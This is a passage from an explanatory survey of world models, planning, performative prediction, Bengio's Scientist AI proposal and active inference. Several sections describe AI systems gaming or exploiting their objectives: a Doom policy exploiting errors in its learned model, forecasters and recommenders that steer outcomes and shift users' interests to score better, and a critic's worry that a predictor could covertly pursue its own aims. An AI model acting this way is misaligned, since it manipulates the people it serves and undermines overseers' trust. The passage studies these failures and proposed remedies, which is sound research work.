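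Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, went in the other direction. Their largest predictor has 8 billion weights, and they trained it on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. It receives a single picture of the final result, with no intermediate pictures. On a real arm, they also ran two policies trained by behavioural cloning:

| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
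|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the goals came in different forms and the cloned policies had extra training on this type of robot. The planner did worse as the tasks got harder, while the cloned policies did best on the hardest one. The researchers suggest this is because words like "lift" are rare in the demonstrations, which mostly show people picking things up and putting them down. A planner that works from pictures isn't affected by this.

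RoboJEPA scored 27% on pick-and-place, well below V-JEPA 2, though the tests differed in several ways. V-JEPA 2 probably did better because the intermediate pictures helped it.

In simulation, models gained abilities in a regular order as Zholus and colleagues increased the computation used to train them. They could move the arm to a position after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, began to get it round an obstacle at about $10^{21}$, and began to push an object towards a target at about $10^{22}$. Models with under 300 million weights usually left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle.

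### Reinforcement learning on the same recordings

Reinforcement learning can also use recordings that contain no rewards. A program picks a situation from the recordings, treats it as the goal, and assigns a penalty of 1 to each recorded step that doesn't reach it. It can repeat this for any number of goals. A version of Q-learning then estimates how many steps each situation is from each goal, and a policy learns to favour recorded actions that reduce this number. This is a form of offline reinforcement learning, or learning from existing data without trying anything new.

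Sobal, Zhang and colleagues compared such methods with planning in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), using a JEPA model for the planner. Reinforcement learning did very well with plenty of good data. Planning did better when there was little data, when recordings had to be pieced together to reach the goal, and when the environment had a new layout. A likely reason for the last result is that estimates of the distance to a goal depend on where the walls are, whereas a model that has learned how walls block movement is still useful in a new layout.

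Neither offline reinforcement learning nor planning is better in general, and the choice depends on the data. Both can learn from the same recordings and accept new goals later. Offline reinforcement learning estimates how good each action is for reaching a goal, and does most of its computation in advance. A planner learns what each action does and uses those predictions to choose actions when it has to act, which is slower but more flexible.

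### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A planner chooses the plan its model rates best, and a plan may get a good rating only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 1,000 plans would each take 10 hours, but the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 hour. On average, the plan that looks fastest will appear to take about 6.8 hours. Considering more plans makes the underestimate larger, because there are more chances to find a large error.

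In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a learned model to train a policy instead of planning at each step, and the policy exploited errors in the model. It had to dodge fireballs in a version of the game *Doom*, and its score was the number of time steps it survived. It learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters in the model from firing at all. In one setting it scored 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, where random play scores about 210. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, the trick stopped working reliably, and the score in the real game rose to 1,092.

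Learned models offer many opportunities for this. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works that deals mainly with models that generate images or scenes, describes objects that appear or vanish without cause, shapes that drift, and collisions that break the laws of physics. A STRIPS description can be wrong too, but an engineer can read it and correct the mistake.

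One remedy is to replan often, so that the agent detects when a prediction has failed. Another is to keep plans close to the model's training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in those data.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by training a second component to imitate the recorded actions. This component proposes plans, and the planner then adjusts them using the world model, with a penalty for straying far from the proposals. On ten simulated tasks, this method averaged 93.5%, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. On a task called Transport, the scores were 83.3% and 2.8%. Some of the gain must come from starting with better plans, so the results don't show how much harm model errors had been doing. The method still uses no reward, but it combines planning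 with imitation.

### Goals beyond the planning horizon

Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Planners therefore usually look only a short way ahead, and judging plans by how close they end to the goal can then fail. For example, a robot might be one metre from its goal with a wall in between, and the nearest door five metres along the wall. The route through the door is about ten metres long. If the robot can plan only two metres ahead, every plan that heads for the door leaves it further from the goal in a straight line, so it stays where it is.

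The standard remedy is to add an estimate of the cost that remains after the end of the plan:

$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_H}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t + \hat V(\hat z_{H+1})\Bigr]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $\hat V$ is the estimate of the cost still to come. This is the Bellman equation extended over several steps, with costs in place of rewards. With a good $\hat V$, moving two metres towards the door would count as progress, because eight metres would remain instead of ten.

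Critics of planning without reward can argue that this brings reward learning back, since such estimates usually come from reinforcement learning. One famous example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It searches through possible moves, but it judges the resulting positions with a network trained on wins and losses from games the program played against itself.

However, the estimate can come from elsewhere. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions with a function that its engineers had largely written and tuned by hand.

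Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, get the estimate from recordings that contain no rewards, using the same penalty of 1 per step as in offline reinforcement learning. They train the encoder so that the distance between two encodings reflects the number of steps needed to get from one situation to the other. The best version lets the distance differ by direction, as it would with a one-way door. In a room divided by a wall, this version raised the success rate from 55% to 71% with recordings of short steps, and from 89% to 96% with longer ones. In mazes with new layouts, it raised the rate from 54% to 63%. The version with an ordinary distance reached 49% in the mazes, which was worse than plain prediction.

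This result partly supports the critics. The penalties come from a program, not the environment, and they concern actions the system didn't try itself. Like the Decision Transformer, the system therefore falls just outside the narrow definition of reinforcement learning. But its learning rule comes straight from reinforcement learning, and it improved the planner.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) does not use values of this kind. It stacks several JEPA models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. Details that change quickly, such as the positions of a walking robot's legs, are hard to predict far in advance, so the higher levels tend to drop them and keep the robot's position. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first predicted situation on that route becomes the goal for the level below, and this repeats down to the level that produces movements.

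In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached the goal 18% of the time with one level of planning and 73% of the time with three, which also took less computation. Planning in stages and using different encodings at each level both contributed to the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues used the three-level model with only a single level of planning, but measured distance with the top level's encodings, it succeeded only 22% of the time. Planning in stages with the same encodings at every level achieved only a little over half the full system's success rate.

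More levels don't always help. The three-level system did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared the planned paths with those people had taken, and didn't run the plans.

Long tasks therefore need some measure of progress other than plain distance, but it doesn't have to come from reward. It is still unclear whether stacked models can handle much longer tasks. Fu and colleagues' method, which doesn't stack models, reached goals 100 steps away in 46.2% of tests on four tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

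### Whether general agents must contain a model

Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that robots should react directly to what they sense rather than plan with a model, because the world is its own best model. Many policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning work without a separate model of the world. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such a policy is general enough, it contains a model of the world itself.

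Their environment is a Markov decision process without the reward. An agent in their sense is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal is a series of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. The agent may be imperfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who knows the policy can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

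$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The can-collecting robot has a 0.8 chance of keeping a high charge during a search. If its policy achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the estimate of this probability is off by at most 0.19 when $n$ is 11, 0.06 when $n$ is 101, and 0.02 when $n$ is 1,001. Agents that can handle longer series of sub-goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

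The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices, as one might infer someone's beliefs from their bets. Suppose the robot will search 100 times on a high charge. It can aim for the charge to drop at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A good agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. If it switches at about 20, the probability that the charge drops during a search must be about 20 in 100, or 0.2.

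Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem applies only to agents that are good at a wide range of multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect at goals for the next step may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. The two-square vacuum cleaner and the engineer's two-line rule therefore don't need a world model. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these conditions,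 and to less general agents.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem shows that such an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain a world model in this sense, although it would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows.

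They also write that a general agent must have *learned* its model, but the theorem doesn't prove this. A planner with a complete and accurate hand-written model would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was made. It would apply equally to a policy learned from reward, a policy learned from demonstrations and a planner like Shakey's, if they were general enough. This is a reason to expect world models in capable agents of every kind, but it is not evidence about whether an agent needs reward to acquire one.

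## Predictive systems that influence what they predict

A planner uses predictions to choose actions. Other systems only publish their predictions, but these can still affect the world because people act on them. If a newspaper's forecasting program announces that a bank will probably suffer a run, some readers will withdraw their money and make a run more likely. Some forecasts influence people in ways that make the future easier to predict, and certain ways of training a forecaster favour those forecasts. A forecaster trained in one of these ways can end up steering events, even if nobody designed it to act. Chan and colleagues mentioned this possibility when they argued that reinforcement learning isn't the only way to build agents.

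### A forecast that changes its own odds

Suppose that publishing a forecast of $p$ makes the bank run happen with probability

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

A forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, because it makes the probability exactly 0.5. No other forecast is. A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the run happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. The expected error is

$$f(1-f) + (p-f)^2$$

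The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second how far the forecast is from the true probability.

| Forecast | True probability | Uncertainty | Mismatch | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent forecast has the highest expected error, since the formula simplifies to $0.2 + 0.2p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. A forecast of 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the error. But it also calms the depositors, which makes the outcome less uncertain and lowers the error by 0.09.

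Suppose a company runs a copy of the program in each of 100 towns, with slightly different forecasts. Every few years it replaces the copies that had the largest errors with copies of those that had the smallest. The forecasts will drift towards 0 in some towns and 1 in others, and the chance of a bank run will move with them, to 20% and 80% respectively. The expected error is 0.20 in both cases, so the selection favours neither calming a town nor ruining its bank. This can happen even if none of the programs contains any information about how depositors react.

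Extreme forecasts score best here because the forecast strongly influences the outcome. If the 0.6 in the formula were below 0.5, a self-consistent forecast of 0.5 would have the lowest error, but only because it is exactly in the middle. If the self-consistent forecast is 0.3 and the influence is only 0.2, a forecast of about 0.23 has the lowest error, and it makes the true probability about 0.29. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme. In 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

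### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that arise when people use the model, and $\ell$ the error on one case. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good model:

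$$\text{stable:}\quad \theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

$$\text{optimal:}\quad \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

A stable model has the lowest error of any candidate on the data it produced. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data it would have produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as counterfactual. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

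Different training procedures lead to different kinds of model. Suppose the program starts with a forecast of 0.9, and its developers regularly retrain it to match how often bank runs have occurred. The forecast falls to 0.74, then 0.64, then 0.59, and eventually settles at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and changing the model doesn't change the data too much. If the effect on the data is small enough, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Otherwise they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which looking for a stable model leads to the highest possible error, as it does with the bank.

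A single training step shows the difference. When the forecast is 0.6, the true probability is 0.56. Ordinary gradient descent treats the outcome as unaffected by the forecast, so it lowers the forecast towards 0.56. A procedure that also accounts for the forecast's effect on depositors raises it, because the total error falls as the forecast moves from 0.6 towards 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a better scoring rule can fix the problem for yes-or-no questions if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rule has to make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*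 (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and proposes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Even a forecaster that is always honest may have several self-consistent forecasts to choose from. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example, these are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The first and last have the same expected error, 0.09, although the bank is safe under the first and will probably fail under the last. Retraining leads to 0.1 if the initial forecast is below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it is above. The training neither favours the bad result nor prevents it, and checking the forecasts against events wouldn't reveal a problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds more generally that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

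### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training procedures produce learners that exploit such effects. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns of. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve the learner's score but the learner wouldn't learn it even with unlimited capacity and experience. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the scoring stays the same.

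The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so the intended answer is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second lowers the total to about 1.25, because the error on the second rises from 1 to about 1.25 but the error on the first disappears.

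Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. By the time the learner makes a prediction, its previous prediction has already determined whether the first number will vary. A high prediction can only increase the current error, so training pushes the prediction back towards 0.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (learning how to learn). It trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 tends to have a lower error, so the training procedure copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though each one still used ordinary gradient descent between rounds of copying. Shorter intervals between rounds also made failure more common.

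The second test is for reinforcement learning. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's present reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward on the next move by 1. The discount factor is 0, so only the present reward counts and the agent should defect. Cooperating is a failure because the agent gives up present reward to improve its own future situation. A standard policy-learning method defected almost every time, but with population-based training and large populations, agents often learned to cooperate.

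Q-learning sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without those conditions the agent always learned to defect. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would have an average value of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly gets −0.5 after defecting and 0 after cooperating, so cooperating can look just as good. This resembles the model that treated its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was.

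The proposed remedy is context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step. When a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the first. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near-normal levels in both tests, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

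### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Seeing an article at the top made that type of user more interested in similar ones. The more the top article interested users, the more likely they became to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning about its users, by changing their interests, or by keeping only the users who were easy to predict.

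Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate of its 20 networks. It made no other changes, such as adjusting the learning rate. Over 20 trials, the copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

More accurate networks might cause more change anyway, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks with equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect. The results held only if the site began with a roughly even mix of users and if loyalty changed faster than interests.

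Context swapping failed here. It slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and made no clear difference to the users when there was one. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this problem because the sites become so different that a network trained on one is no longer right for another.

The simulation tests whether an outer loop makes the change that recommendations cause in people larger. It assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't be evidence that they do. Evidence about real users is mixed. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. Three months may be too short to show an effect, and the ordinary feeds were not built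 only to predict clicks.

Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They used records of users' behaviour to estimate how a new recommender would change their preferences, then penalised changes that went beyond a range considered safe. In simulations, the method avoided manipulation while keeping users engaged. Unlike context swapping, it requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable.

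Language models are an unusual case because they can be asked to predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' self-predictions with what they did on nine evaluations. The correlation was only 0.04 when the models simply described themselves. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour taught it some narrow self-predictions, but also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict. This is a performative effect inside a single network. It would be steering only if training favoured the change because it made the behaviour easier to predict.

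### Agency or a side effect of selection

Chan and colleagues associate four characteristics with agency: underspecification (nobody specifies how to reach the goal), direct impact (no person in between), behaviour that looks directed at a measurable objective, and long-term planning. The simulated recommender has the first three to some degree. Nobody specifies how it should become accurate, it shows users articles directly, and selection makes it behave as though accuracy were its aim. But it doesn't plan. It predicts the next click, and any optimisation for later clicks comes from the outer loop that selects which networks to copy.

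In the first unit test, the learner consists of two adjustable parameters, so it can't represent the effect of its predictions. If someone reversed the rule, so that a high prediction made the other number more variable, the learner would keep making high predictions until further training changed them. A forecaster with a model of its own influence could switch at once. The unit-test learner's steering is therefore best described as a side effect of selection, while this forecaster's steering would be much closer to planning. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory is about the second kind of forecaster, which has an accurate model of how its forecasts affect the outcome and chooses the forecast with the best expected score.

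Neither case is a good counterexample to the claim that only learning from reward produces agents. The outer loop scores predictions after they have affected the world and keeps the learners with the best scores. Accuracy then works as a reward for actions the system tried, even if the developers call the task prediction. Like evolutionary search, population-based training only marginally meets the narrow definition of a reinforcement learning method. The defender's reply to Chan and colleagues, that the predictor learned from an unintended reward, is right about these experiments.

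### Training without the incentive

The incentive is absent when no prediction can affect the data used to judge it. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text meets this condition because the next word is already written. Retraining on new data can still create feedback, since people may have acted on the earlier model's output, but each round treats the data as given, which leads towards stable predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues find similar results for prediction markets in which every trader is small. Another option is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the feedback, but the answer may be of little use to someone who plans to act on it.

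Developers can easily bring the incentive back by accident if they add an outer loop. For example, they might train ten versions on the same fixed data, release them all and keep the one that is most accurate with real users.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build very capable systems that avoid such loops altogether. He and his colleagues describe the proposal, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper lists three properties of agents: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep intelligence and minimise the other two. Its only output would be an estimate of the probability that a statement is true.

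*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions in more detail. The training data distinguish established facts from things that people said. For instance, a claim that the Earth is flat is recorded as something a certain organisation said on a certain date. The predictor must then explain why people say what they do, including when they lie or pursue goals, instead of continuing their text as a language model would. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset.

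No part of the training may reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. That also rules out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release. Later observations can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary facts. The predictor does learn what effects its forecasts would have, and a forecast $q$ of an event $y$ in a situation $x$ should satisfy

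$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. In the first bank example this gives 0.5. If several forecasts qualify, ordinary program code around the predictor chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect. It could therefore publish 0.1 instead of 0.9 and spare the bank. The code also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

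The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If possible predictors are grouped by training error, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They don't measure either number for a real system.

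### What critics say about Scientist AI

A reader commenting on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A system trained only to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player, with no change to the model, as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. The commenter also points out that several models of the world might fit the data, each giving consistent answers to every question. A superintelligent predictor could choose between them for its own purposes, and people might be unable to tell.

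The point about chess moves is correct, and prompted language models illustrate it too. Bengio accepts it. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that one can turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely. But the goal would then be in the question, where people could read it, as it is in a language model's prompt.

The worry about competing world models is harder to answer. In theory, the Bayesian posterior fully determines the prediction, because it weights all the models by how well they explain the data and how plausible they were beforehand. But a real predictor only approximates the posterior, so its errors could still favor one model over another, which is what worries the critic. Bengio and colleagues reply that harmful errors would have to be coordinated, which rarely happens by chance. This is plausible if errors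 are more or less random, but less convincing if a capable network develops an internal process with aims of its own, a possibility they acknowledge and don't claim to have completely ruled out.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which is more likely. They define a symmetry condition meant to capture indifference to consequences, and show that a predictor satisfying it can't push the number towards, say, 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5 when the number was negative. One limit is that the condition still allows the predictor to push the number towards 0 from both sides, because 0 is its own mirror image. They also say the condition is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

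In the same online discussion of the 2025 paper, another participant defends the general approach without relying on a sharp line, arguing that dangerous agency seems more likely when training depends on outcomes, when those outcomes are further in the future, and when the system interacts more closely with the world. A system trained on a company's share price over several years would be at one extreme, and a predictor trained on fixed data at the other. Krueger and colleagues' experiments fit this view, since the same learners began to steer once an outer loop evaluated them by later results.

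## Active inference: acting to make predictions come true

Krueger and colleagues counted it as a failure when a learner made its own data easier to predict. Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, makes something similar the basis of all behaviour. An agent's model of the world predicts the outcomes the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make its observations match those predictions. For example, a robot that "expects" a charged battery goes to recharge when the gauge drops.

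In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel presented the idea as a challenge to reinforcement learning. They used the mountain-car problem, in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. They exposed the agent to a controlled environment that moved it towards the target, so it learned to expect this motion. It then acted to fulfil that expectation in the ordinary environment. Friston and colleagues stress that they needed no notion of reward, value or utility, although they did have to choose what the agent would learn to expect.

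### The Markov blanket

Active inference marks an agent's boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. *Answering Schrödinger's question* divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside can't influence directly, and active states, which the outside can't influence directly. In the can-collecting robot, the sensor readings and motor commands could form the blanket, with the program inside and the cans outside.

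Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent can change at will, whereas a Markov blanket depends on which variables influence which. There can still be more than one place to draw the boundary. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes blankets nested inside one another, starting with single cells. *Answering Schrödinger's question* even mentions carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web. In a coding agent, one could try to draw a blanket around the language model alone or around the model and its scaffold.

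Friston's broader "free energy principle" holds that the inside of such a system behaves as if it were inferring what is outside. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that published definitions of the blanket are not equivalent, and gave counterexamples to a central step in the original argument. A reply, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accepts some of their points but denies that any defeats the principle. The dispute matters for claims about cells and brains, but engineers can build an agent that minimises free energy whichever side is right.

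### Free energy, now and in the future

Variational free energy measures how badly an agent's model and beliefs fit what it has just observed:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o, s)] = -\ln P(o) + \mathrm{KL}[\,Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\,]$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $s$ the hidden state of the world, $P$ the agent's model and $Q$ its belief about the state. The first term on the right is surprise, which is large when the observation has low probability under the model. The second term measures how far the belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give, and it is zero when they agree.

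An agent can lower free energy through perception, which improves its belief, or through action, which changes what it will observe next. If the robot's model gives a charged battery a probability of 0.9 and a low one 0.1, the surprise is 2.3 when the robot sees a low battery and 0.1 when it sees a charged one, so recharging reduces surprise.

Taken literally, this invites wishful thinking, because a robot that strongly expects a charged battery might misread its gauge. Agents that plan ahead usually avoid the problem by keeping two sets of probabilities. They use $Q$ to predict what each action would lead to, as accurately as they can, and a separate distribution $\tilde P$ to represent which observations they prefer. They then choose the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy, which Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives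 in its most common form:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}[\ln \tilde P(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}[\,Q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\,]\bigr]$$

The first term is low when the agent expects observations it prefers. The second is low when the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs a lot.

### When a look is worth more than a guess

A standard test problem has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. In the version used in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), the reward is 10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening, which identifies the correct door 85% of the time. The paper uses these rewards directly in place of the logarithms of preferences.

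Opening a door immediately is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$ on average. Listening once and then opening the likelier door is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 - 1 = -7.5$. Listening also reduces the agent's uncertainty by 0.27 nats, from 0.69 to 0.42 (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The expected free energy is 45 for opening a door immediately and $7.5 - 0.27 = 7.23$ for listening, so the agent listens.

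The information term hardly matters here, since an agent that cared only about reward would listen too. It can matter when less is at stake. Suppose the right door is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and listening costs 0.8:

| Plan | Expected reward | Information gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listen, then open the likelier door | −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

A reward maximiser would guess. The active-inference agent listens, giving up 0.1 on average in order to know more.

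### Turning preferences into rewards

Wei translates between the two theories by defining the preferences through a reward $R$:

$$\tilde P(o) \propto \exp(\lambda R(o))$$

The logarithm of the preference is then the reward multiplied by $\lambda$, plus a constant. Minimising expected free energy is therefore the same as maximising reward plus $1/\lambda$ times the information gained. When $\lambda$ is large, preferences are strong and the information term matters little.

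Cooper and Velasquez prove a similar equivalence for tasks in which gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged. When rewards are measured in nats, the weight on information is exactly 1. They see this as a major advantage because other methods have to tune that weight for each task. But choosing the scale of the rewards still amounts to choosing the weight. If we multiply every reward in the table by ten, listening scores $-1 + 0.27 = -0.73$ and the agent guesses. The same change would not affect the choices of a reward maximiser.

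A related approach, control as inference, derives reward-seeking behaviour from probability without a preferred distribution. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the method, which defines a "success" event with probability $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a reward of at most zero, and infers which actions are likely given success. If two actions are equally likely beforehand and have rewards of 0 and −1, the first has a 73% probability given success. With rewards of 0 and −5, its probability is over 99%. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that active inference puts goals into the agent's prior expectations, while control as inference puts them into the event it conditions on.

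### What is still different

The main remaining difference is that active inference includes the value of information in its objective, while reinforcement learners often explore by adding random actions or a bonus for novelty. This difference is smaller than it looks because, as Wei points out, the best reward-maximising policy in a partly hidden world already gathers information when that leads to more reward, as in the tiger example.

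The standard form of active inference plans as if the agent won't be able to update its beliefs later, which makes information look useless for earning reward. The information term partly makes up for this. A newer, recursive form, "sophisticated inference", takes later updates into account. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that sophisticated inference can maximise reward over any finite number of steps, whereas the standard form can only do so one step ahead. But the recursive form already values information for the reward it will bring, so Wei warns that adding the information term may distract the agent from its task.

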